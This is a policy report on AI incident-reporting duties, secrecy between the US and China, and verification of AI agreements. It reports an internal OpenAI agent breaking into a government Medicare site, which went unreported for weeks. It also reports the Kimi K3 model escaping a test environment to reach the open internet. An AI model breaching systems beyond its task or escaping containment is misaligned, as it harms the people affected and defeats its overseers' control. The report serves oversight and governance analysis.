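The European Union has stronger legal powers over American developers than the American government. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary code that accompanies the act allows developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report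 a serious cybersecurity breach.

If OpenAI had an accident that harmed European systems, EU officials might have a right to the details before US officials did. But they couldn't simply pass those details to the Chinese government, because the EU AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

China's deadlines are by far the shortest. They come from cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 and apply to incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. The rules mainly cover harm to the networks an operator runs, so it is unclear whether they would require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had broken into someone else's computers abroad, which is the case a foreign government would care about most.

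Chinese officials can also ask questions without relying on these rules, because a 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. But a legal right to information doesn't mean the information exists. A Chinese developer with a four-hour reporting deadline and the same monitoring as OpenAI would have met the deadline but still reported the Medicare breach nearly eight weeks after it happened.

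Britain has capable testers but cannot compel anyone to let them test models, which is why Washington could put Britain's access to the newest American models in doubt in September.

### Models that no outsider has seen

The agent that broke into the Medicare site was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Most oversight begins later than internal use. The 30-day period in Trump's order comes just before a developer shares a model with outside partners, and the November House bill applies before release or deployment. China's registration rules cover services offered to the public. The EU's act mostly concerns models on the market, and its preamble largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal purposes.

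A developer can use a powerful model in-house for months before any of these rules applies, perhaps to write code or help build the next model. A rival has most reason to worry about this period, because a lead could grow without anyone outside the company noticing. The home government may not notice either. Trump's order lets developers consult the government about models still under development but does not require them to.

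California is a partial exception because its law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover the right subject, but they rely on developers' own assessments, and three months is a long time in AI development. The new version of the FRONTIER Act would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems do much of the work in building their successors.

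More testing before release would not close this gap by itself. Tests measure capabilities, but the Medicare breach was a matter of conduct, and the evidence was in OpenAI's logs. Even a perfect 30-day evaluation of the same model in July could have missed it unless the testers also read the logs closely. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher interviewed for Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), said that an agent can complete its task and still have made a huge mistake along the way, which only shows up if somebody examines every step. There are billions of runs to search, so other AI systems would have to do most of the reading.

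The Associated Press notes that AI developers can also limit the access of the independent evaluators they invite, or stop using them.

### Do security agencies already know?

Governments certainly know more than they publish. The NSA's tests are classified, and CAISI, which the administration has renamed, has stopped publishing its research. At the December meeting on the accord, officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, so the government had evidently looked into it. The Trump administration can also put a lot of pressure on companies that want federal contracts and export licences. On this view, the weak laws are a poor guide to what Washington can find out when it wants to.

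This argument is fairly persuasive about capabilities. The NSA may well know more than anyone else outside the company about how well an American model can break into a computer network.

It is less persuasive about conduct, and the Medicare documents offer a rare check. They show that the ASD, one of the NSA's closest foreign partners, heard about the breach from the hacked agency on 15 September, contacted OpenAI the next day to find out more, and then helped arrange a call with the company's security team for the following week. The ASD would hardly have needed to do this if it had already known what happened. The NSA might have known and not told the ASD for three months, but more likely it didn't know.

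American law also makes it harder for the NSA to spy on American companies than on foreign ones. The agency may therefore know things about a Chinese developer's internal work that it could not lawfully collect about OpenAI's.

Staffing is another reason for doubt. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which might give them more influence but won't enable them to read more logs.

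### What a reporting duty would require at home

If the United States and China agreed to warn each other within 24 hours of discovering a serious AI incident, they would first have to decide whose discovery starts the 24-hour period.

If a 24-hour international deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, Washington could break the agreement before it had heard anything. California's ordinary deadline for companies to report is 15 days, New York's will be 72 hours, and Moran's bill would allow a week. If the deadline instead starts when the government learns of the incident, a government can comply by not asking its companies any questions. The better solution is to start the clock with the company and make the domestic deadline shorter than the international one. If companies had to send a first notice within 12 hours, with no explanation needed, officials would have another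 12 to send the warning abroad.

A short deadline doesn't help with incidents that the company hasn't found. OpenAI's review of its old runs was voluntary and came weeks after the breach. A domestic law would need to require developers to monitor their agents continuously, including those used only in-house, and to keep the logs long enough for investigators to check them.

Australia's experience suggests that notices should go to a staffed office that all developers know about, with the technical skill to recognise a serious case and the authority to alert a minister at any hour. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, which was reasonable for the damage to its own website but missed why an AI agent breaking into a government system mattered to everyone else. In the United States, the same office should receive whatever California and New York collect, since a foreign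 government will not accept that the federal government did not know what a state knew.

The office would also need people to find out what had happened. A Republican bill from November would create a national board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no regulatory powers and that nobody could face liability because of its findings. That protection may encourage engineers to talk. But the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, so it could support a later, fuller report but not the first warning.

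Finally, a government that has heard of no incidents should explain how thoroughly it looked. It could tell its rival how many developers it had asked, whether they had searched the logs of their internal agents, and up to what date, without revealing what any model can do. The rival could then judge how likely the government was to have heard about an incident. If one came to light later, the rival could check whether the search should have found it.

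## What do states keep out of these channels?

A government that knows something important about its country's AI may keep it to itself. It can join a forum whose rules exclude the subject, refuse to answer when asked, or give an answer that is false or leaves out the awkward part. A rival misses the information in each case, but it should interpret the three differently. An exclusion applies to every member, so the rival can't infer from it what any one of them is hiding. A refusal at least shows the rival what information it is missing. A partial answer can do more harm than either, because the rival may take it for the whole truth.

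### Military and intelligence uses

The clearest exclusion is in the UN General Assembly resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It limits their activities to "the non-military domain", which rules out any discussion of how armed forces use AI.

Negotiators tightened this wording over a few weeks in the summer of 2025. In the UN General Assembly's second draft, the phrase "non-military domain" described only an earlier UN agreement on digital policy. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By the fourth draft, dated 17 July, "focuses on" had become "limited to", and the limit also covered the work of the panel and the Dialogue. The drafts do not record which governments asked for the change.

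The UN handles military AI separately. The General Assembly's December 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". This division makes sense for a missile guidance system, but a general-purpose model can help a bank find flaws in its own software or an army find them in an enemy's. Neither resolution gives anyone a mandate to examine both uses together. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is also limited to civilian AI.

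The panel's exclusion covers only military purposes, so a civilian spy agency's use of AI is not formally off limits, but no state is likely to volunteer an account of such use. The United States and China have shared only principles with each other on military AI, such as the 2024 statement on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They have not said which systems their forces use or for what.

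### Government tests of unreleased models

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of the kind its agreements with developers allow, including some of advanced models that the developers had not yet released.

By the end of that month, CAISI and its predecessor had published reports on at least five evaluations of named models. Two were the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese models presumably don't count towards the 40 evaluations, since their developers have no agreements with CAISI. If so, the public has seen full reports on about one in twenty of those, though some developers may have described others in their system cards.

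In June, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to take down the 5 May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out President Trump's new executive order. NIST had already emailed the announcement to its subscribers.

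The order itself points towards more secrecy. Under it, the White House will share the results of its classified hacking tests with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Developers can insist on nondisclosure terms when they hand over a model. Even American legislators have trouble finding out how models are judged. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security. If Beijing doesn't know the standard, it can't infer much from Washington's decision to let a model go on sale.

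In July CAISI published two more assessments, both of Chinese models. NIST assessed GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3. Either officials had lifted the halt by then or they had never meant it to cover foreign models.

One obvious motive for treating reports on Chinese and American models differently is that only reports on Chinese weaknesses help American companies sell their products. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a Republican senator's appeal to the White House, in which Budd praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

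CAISI has also become more selective about what it publishes on Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August about press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish results "as appropriate". Khanna asked for an explanation by 1 September.

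In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the White House still would not answer specific questions about the agency and instead sent a statement about American leadership in AI.

### Chips, thefts and plans

The United States and China have no channel in which either government is asked how many AI chips it has. The best public estimates come from private researchers. China has an extra reason to withhold its number, because an honest count could reveal how many restricted American chips had reached it and help Washington block the route they took. Neither government is likely to publish the computing capacity of its military and spy agencies.

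Companies often keep security failures quiet as well. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had stolen details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum early in 2023. OpenAI's executives told their staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the thief was a private individual and had taken no customer data. A victim who suspects a rival state has a further reason for silence, because if the suspicion is right, the rival would learn from an announcement only that the victim had noticed the theft.

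Failures are harder to hide when other people can run the model. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. A security researcher reported the incident, so its disclosure did not depend on the Chinese government or the developer.

States publish AI strategies, but these tend to describe goals and leave out what the state would do if it fell behind or its rival cheated. In its 2017 plan, China said it aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI was also public, except for a classified annex that dealt partly with countering adversaries' use of AI.

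### Has any government lied about its AI?

There is no documented case of a government giving a rival a false answer about AI through one of these channels. This is weak evidence of honesty, because governments have been asked so few questions through them that they would need to lie about. The Soviet Union could submit false returns under the Biological Weapons Convention only because a form included questions about its laboratories.

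Refusals are easier to find, though the best-documented ones involve journalists and legislators, not rival states. The closest example between the United States and China is the 2024 meeting in Geneva. American participants said the Chinese delegates turned from runaway AI to export controls. The delegates could have been avoiding the question, or they could have cared more about chips.

Selective answers are common, particularly from companies. The Decoder noted that DeepSeek used benchmarks it had chosen itself to present V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models. The six incident reports that OpenAI published in September left out the Medicare breach. Among governments, the best-documented example is CAISI's output since May 2026. It contains a good deal about Chinese models and mentions American ones mainly for comparison, so the overall picture can be lopsided even if every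 report is accurate.

### When withholding protects people

Some secrecy has nothing to do with gaining an advantage over a rival. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay for the Network published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) in 2026, Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default, with three exceptions.

- **Dangerous content.** To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers may need detailed questions and correct answers. Publishing these would give everyone the instructions.
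- **Ways round safeguards.** A full account of how testers tricked a model is also a guide for criminals who want to do the same.
- **Unused test questions.** Some have to stay private so that developers can't train new models on them.

ISED also distinguishes between audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under controls, and the developer may need all the details to fix its model. If evaluators can't release a dataset, they should explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps supply harmless sample questions.

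An evaluator who is worried about weapons can still name the model, describe the test and publish the score, which helps outsiders judge whether safety is the real reason for a secret. For example, NIST reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, and readers can use that finding without seeing the questions. Scale AI keeps the test data private for DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. But FedScoop reported in October that the benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and that about 30 leading models got roughly half of them right on average.

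The public doesn't know which models most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations covered. Safety alone can't explain this, but a wish to protect developers' trade secrets or to keep Beijing uncertain might.

Even a rule made for safety can let states share information with allies while keeping it from rivals. ISED suggests that evaluators could send methods for defeating safeguards to members of the Network, which China has not joined. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) had earlier proposed that the British and American institutes sort their information by whether to share it with the Network, withhold it, or decide case by case. If even close partners need such a system, a US-China channel would need a much stricter one.

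### Should a rival treat silence as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument implying that much of this secrecy should collapse by itself. Their arguments concerned sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. If buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, sellers of good products will speak up. Silence then looks even worse, so sellers of fairly good products speak up too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain by speaking up.

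Suppose a government's control over its developers' AI agents is good, fair or poor, and a rival who knew which would score it 100, 50 or 30. The rival thinks the three are equally likely, so it gives a silent government the average, 60. A government with good control can raise its score to 100 by proving it. Once the rival expects this, it infers that a silent government has fair or poor control and lowers its score for silence to 40. A government with fair control can then raise its score to 50 by proving that its control is fair. Only governments with poor control stay silent, so the rival lowers its score for silence to 30 and learns the truth even about a government that discloses nothing.

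The argument works reasonably well for open-weight models. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro had no score for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A reader who took the omission as bad news would have been right, since V4 did badly when CAISI ran the test. DeepSeek could not hide much by omitting the score, because outsiders could run the model.

Voluntary disclosure works badly between governments, mainly because they can't prove most of what matters. If nobody can check, a government with poor control can claim good control as easily as one that has it, so a rival will sensibly ignore both claims.

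Proof also harms the government that discloses it when it shows the rival something to exploit. Suppose this harm takes away 30 points. A government with good control still gains by disclosing, because it ends up with 70 (100 − 30) and would get at most 60 by staying silent. A government with fair control would end up with 20 (50 − 30), which is less than the 30 it would get for silence from even the most suspicious rival. It therefore stays quiet, and the rival can't tell it from a government with poor control. If the harm were 70 points, all three governments would stay quiet and the rival would learn nothing from their silence.

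The example also assumes that every government wants a high score. This is reasonable for safety but not for capabilities, since a state may gain from looking either stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose the same scores now measure capability, proof costs nothing, and the rival thinks the government is equally likely to want a high estimate or a low one. A government that wants to look strong will stay silent if its score is 30 or 50, and one that wants to look weak will stay silent if its score is 100. These three cases are equally likely and their average is 60, which was the rival's original estimate. The rival therefore learns nothing from silence, even though every government could have proved its score.

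A government may also be silent because its developers have told it nothing. And where a forum's rules exclude a subject, as the UN panel's rules exclude military AI, nobody expects states to address it, so nobody can hold a particular state's silence against it.

A channel could make silence more informative if both sides received the same specific questions and a fixed deadline for answering, because a missing answer would then be noticeable. The questions should start with safety, where both sides want to look good. For example, each government might report how many unreleased models it had tested in the past year and for which dangers, without disclosing the results. The United States has already shown that it can publish such a number safely, although it reportedly tried to withdraw the number afterward.

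The table lists the main kinds of information that states withhold, along with the other ways a rival might get them.

| Information | Does any channel carry it? | How else a rival might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Only general principles, such as human control over nuclear weapons | Exercises, arms fairs, procurement notices, spying |
| Intelligence uses | No | Leaks, spying, traces in hacked networks |
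| Government tests of unreleased models | Some results, between allies | Testing the model after its release, leaks |
| Chip stocks and state computing capacity | No, though scientific assessments repeat private estimates | Sales records, satellite pictures, power use |
| Dangerous test content | Possibly, among trusted evaluators | Writing its own questions, or recording those that foreign testers put to its models |
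| Serious AI accidents | The planned US-China channel might | Victims, company reports, journalists |
| Thefts of models or secrets | No | Court cases, leaks, or being the thief |
| Strategic plans | Only published strategies and leaders' statements | Budgets, spying, watching what the state does |

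## Does openness about AI safety give a rival useful intelligence?

A state may withhold information that it would be happy to share because sharing it would reveal something else. Computer logs could show that a data centre had kept to an agreed limit on training AI models, but they might also show how often its chips fail and which projects its owner puts first. This is collateral inference, which means learning something from disclosed data other than what its owner meant it to show.

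### How much access a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019) modeled this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two states that agreed to limit their weapons could both save a great deal of money, yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Since a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, Coe and Vaynman asked why states refuse to do so.

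In their model, state B could develop a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent this. In each round, A either acts against B, for example by attacking it or building more weapons of its own, or offers a peaceful settlement of their dispute. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to work on the weapon in secret, which costs money and may fail. Before the next round, A receives a signal. It never indicates secret work when there was none, and it is more likely to reveal actual work if B is open to monitoring.

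Under a deal, B gives up the weapon and A makes B more generous offers in return. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B has no reason to cheat if:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and d is the chance that monitoring exposes work that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most that B could lose if the deal collapsed, G is what B would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. A finished weapon becomes known without monitoring, so monitoring matters only while the work is unfinished.

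For example, if p is 10%, G is 60 and k is 2, cheating is worth 4 to B (0.1 × 60 − 2). If S is 10, B must face a 40% chance of losing it to offset this. The weapon would be discovered without monitoring 10% of the time, so monitoring has to catch a third of the other cases (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4).

For a deal between rival states A and B to hold, A must be able to see enough of what B is doing to deter B from cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that A must not learn so much about B's weaknesses that it would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the deal. If A's own spies and satellites can't reveal enough to deter cheating, a deal is possible only if B can safely grant the access that would.

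Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A needs 40 days of inspections a year and B can safely allow only 30. They can't make a deal, although both would gain from one. Better sensors cut A's need to 25 days, so any number from 25 to 30 would work. But if A later gets better software for analysing what its inspectors collect, B may decide that it can safely allow only 20 days. That would rule out a deal, even though nobody had cheated and the sensors worked as well as before.

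In the model, the two states could always make a deal if access carried no security risk, however tempting it was to cheat. They wouldn't need to trust each other, since B could keep opening up until A was satisfied.

### Honest states that refuse inspectors

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and was supporting plots against him. The agency that Iraq used to conceal its weapons work also ran his personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

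States may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. A Chinese government with fewer working AI chips than outsiders believed might refuse access for the same reason, as might an American developer with poor security.

In the mathematical appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state with no arms control deal will stay closed even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would help its rival in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

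The arms races they studied, in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But their evidence for the trade-off comes largely from what officials said and wrote at the time, and officials who disliked a deal for other reasons could also have cited the risk of spying.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify compliance with a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the dispute as a warning for anyone designing checks on AI.

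The two positions seem to fit the model, with one side needing seven inspections and the other willing to tolerate only three. An inspection could settle a doubtful seismic reading, but it was also an opportunity to spy. However, Daley says that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Politicians could also make the remaining doubt look large or small. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that science alone couldn't settle which standard of proof to use.

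The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a ban. Still, the dispute shows a limit of the model. The access that A "needs" depends on how much risk A's politicians will accept, so engineers can't measure it as a fixed quantity. An opponent of an AI agreement could always describe a smaller, better hidden training run that inspectors might miss.

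### Why AI is hard to inspect safely

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely used, they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

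| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from about 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: states use their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: almost no workable deals |

They tested the idea on 24 military technologies. Anti-satellite weapons show the worst combination, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a complete ban, and that inspections would disclose too much about American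 space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" for two reasons. The same kind of model can serve a bank or an army, and an inspector might have to examine its inner workings to find out which. AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so that examination could reveal secrets about many other systems.

That prediction goes beyond their data. They excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and communications equipment, and AI often plays this role. They also treat AI as one technology, although some parts of it are much easier to observe than others. A large data centre is a visible industrial site, and Daley places it between a missile silo and a biotechnology plant in ease of observation. Small experiments are harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*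 (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much physical presence, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

Better sensors may not be enough to show what a rival is doing with AI. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible, after similar talks failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to changes in the missiles, which the Soviet Union had moved into silos that looked quite different from civilian launch sites. If the second explanation is right, a rival with perfect data on a data centre's power use would still not know whether the centre was training a military model or a commercial one.

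Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. An incident channel does this because it carries reports of what an AI agent did, and nobody has to inspect the model. The disadvantage is that governments can usually act only after the damage is done.

### What a rival learns from a safety report

A published safety report reveals less than an inspection because its author decides what goes in, but it can still be useful intelligence. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed both capitals in spring 2026. According to Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest was 27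 years old, and people had checked only about 198 of the flaws by hand.

UK AISI also evaluated the model. The table describes in general terms what a rival can learn from a developer's system card and a government evaluation of this kind.

| Subject | What the rival learns | How it could use this |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Roughly what the model can do, and that such a model is possible | To measure its own lag and decide where to invest |
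| Timing | A date by which the model existed | To estimate how fast the developer is improving |
| Test methods | How skilled testers measure a danger, such as with a simulated attack on a company network | To build similar tests, or to train its own models on them |
| Priorities | Which dangers the developer and its government test most | To guess what they fear and where their defences may be weak |

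The rival doesn't get the model's trained parameters or instructions for building it. It also learns little about newer models that the developer hasn't announced.

News of what a model can do is probably the most valuable intelligence for a rival. Chinese engineers who learn that an AI model can find flaws in every major operating system know the goal is achievable, which makes it easier to justify spending money on it. But Anthropic announced this capability itself, so keeping the safety tests secret wouldn't have concealed it.

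A Chinese analyst might dismiss a company's claim as marketing but believe the British government's evaluation, because its testers had no product to sell. This credibility is why independent tests reduce uncertainty, and it also makes them more useful to a rival as intelligence.

Test methods are the harder case because a rival can't learn them just by using the model. A realistic hacking test that scores attempts automatically can help a developer find out whether its model is dangerous, but it can also help train a model to hack. As with dangerous test questions, evaluators can publish the score and keep the working test private.

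A rival may learn more from a series of reports than from a single one. An analyst who collects two years of system cards can plot a developer's progress and estimate when its next model will arrive, then check the estimate against job advertisements and data centre construction.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose judging joint research by four risks:

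- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could expose sensitive information.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kinds of answers those people prefer. Developers can use this method to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes a model more useful. A state that shared such a method with a rival for safety reasons might also help it build a better product or weapon.

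Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of research and concluded that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. One is verification, or checking whether a state or developer is following agreed rules. The other is shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for safety work. But they warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can involve national security secrets.

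Verification is also a sensible choice because neither side will trust a monitoring device that the other designed in secret, so both have to understand how it works anyway. The seismologists in Geneva had a similar reason to work together on the test ban's monitoring system.

The paper compares the risks of cooperating in each area but doesn't try to measure the benefits. A low-risk project could therefore score well even if neither side learned much from it. The paper's broad categories can also hide differences between projects. For example, a detailed protocol for testing an agent's hacking skills could reveal much more than a protocol for reporting that an agent has escaped.

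Some cooperation already happens without government agreements. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers and has kept that position. Most American papers on the subject still have no foreign co-author.

### Fear of spying and demands for proof

Daley argues that disputes over access can get worse as each side responds to the other. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of computing and allow monitoring of it. A state that fears spying limits the data it provides. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement within the rival country demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

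Better AI could make this problem worse. Software that helps inspectors find a forbidden training run can also find patterns in apparently harmless data. For example, a series of simple reports that a laboratory was complying might reveal how often it ran experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data in ten years, using better software.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He would have experts test how much information leaks when a rival asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test claims about cheating, so that opponents can't keep inventing new reasons for doubt.

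The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty suggests that governments can stop this cycle. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, and decided they couldn't accept this. They settled for narrower inspections, knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

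In that case the demand for proof fell, partly because missiles are physical objects and the treaty banned a whole class of them.

### Proving one thing and nothing else

The same treaty offers an early example of filterability. Inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. According to the paper, no comparable measurement could detect a harmful AI system before it does damage.

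States can also restrict the equipment a rival brings. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly over one another's territory, but the country being observed may first inspect the aircraft to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, set to the agreed level of detail.

Researchers are still trying to make nuclear inspections reveal less. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine by comparing it with another taken from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. A full measurement of the neutrons passing through a warhead could reveal its design, so the device counts neutrons only in a few selected time windows and gives the inspector just those counts.

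The most ambitious method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to him. Their owner wants to prove that they differ in colour without naming either colour. The inspector puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the owner whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the owner would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what either colour is.

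In principle, a developer could use such a proof to show that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model or the data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes the optimistic case that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

The evidence so far is more modest. Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure (revealing as little as possible beyond the answer to the question) measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined checking tasks. He notes that this doesn't show a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) deals with private checks of an AI's work, such as showing an employer that an assessment of a worker's fitness follows from medical records the employer can't see. It cites earlier research finding limits on how quickly anyone can check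 some kinds of computation, even without privacy requirements.

Engineers who want something usable soon are relying on simpler methods. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. Devices would record network traffic, and a secure facility would repeat parts of the computation to see whether the results matched. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace this step only if they became practical. MIRI's *Summary* of its research also describes software that would review AI training code and call in a person only when necessary. Each government would still have to make sure the other hadn't tampered with the software.

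The subject is attracting more researchers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

Alternatively, a neutral body could see everything and report only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off if both states trust the body to report violations and keep spies out. Iraq, for example, had good reason to doubt that the body inspecting it would keep spies out.

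Even a perfect filter would cover only the training runs that a state declares, so it would leave the problem that inspectors had in Iraq before 1991.

### Does sharing always favour the follower?

Supporters of cooperation argue that a country loses little by sharing safety findings, because both sides gain when either avoids an accident. Their best precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, both countries had an obvious interest in preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

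Dodge and Hochberg argue that the country behind in AI gains more from any joint arrangement. They expect China to break an agreement while American law forces American companies to obey it. They say that under past treaties, a state that ignored the limits learned more about the restricted weapons than one that obeyed them. They also warn that China could gain as a "fast-follower" by making the leader share its technology and wait for regulators. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains this warning, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

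Dodge and Hochberg are right that violations are common in arms control, and that a leader has more to lose from sharing technology. But a state that violates an agreement learns from its own forbidden work, not from what its rival discloses. Their main example of a Chinese company learning from American AI is DeepSeek, which they say almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western models. If so, it learned from American products, and withholding safety research wouldn't have stopped it.

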